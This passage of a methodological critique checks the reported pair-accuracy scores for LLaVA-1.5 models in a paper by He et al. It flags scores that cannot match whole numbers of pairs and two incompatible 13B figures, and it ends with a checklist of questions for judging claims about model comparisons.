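A percentage score on 174 pairs must correspond to a whole number of pairs. In the two-by-two table, only 47.70% does, at 83 pairs, while the other three scores would be 54.6, 59.9 and 77.6 pairs. The 47.70% score belongs to LLaVA-1.5 at 336 pixels, the only one of the four that the *Model Zoo* has as a finished model. In the paper's comparison of 7B language models, three models have scores that fit a whole number on both kinds of pair, and three have scores that fit on neither.

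The reason may be harmless, since the scores could be averages over several trained models or some pairs could be missing. He et al. don't mention either. Repeating the test on one model wouldn't produce such averages, because their settings always select the most probable token.

A more serious problem is that two of the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B can't both be right if every pair works as described. The model's overall pair accuracy is 31.16%, and it gave the same answer to both images in 71.09% of pairs. Getting a pair right requires two different answers, so these figures should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 102.25%.

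This also affects the paper's claim that full fine-tuning beats LoRA on identical data. The same model is the main example, with full fine-tuning ahead by 6.7 points on co-occurrence pairs and 1.4 on similarity pairs. On POPE, the *Model Zoo* lists the opposite order, with 85.9 for full fine-tuning and 86.7 for LoRA. The same issue could also explain why the 13B model did so much worse than the 7B one.

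### Questions to ask of any such claim

1. What else differs between the models, including their data, training stages, number of visual tokens and the exact version of the language model?
2. Did the researchers train the models for this comparison, and can you identify each checkpoint?
3. How many test items does the gain represent?
4. Is the gain larger than the variation between repeated training runs?
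5. Do the percentages match whole numbers of items, and are related scores compatible?
6. Does the effect have the same direction in every model family, including any that the summary leaves out?
7. If the claim is about combining two changes, did the researchers also test each change alone?
8. Do the abstract, the tables and the conclusion credit the same part?
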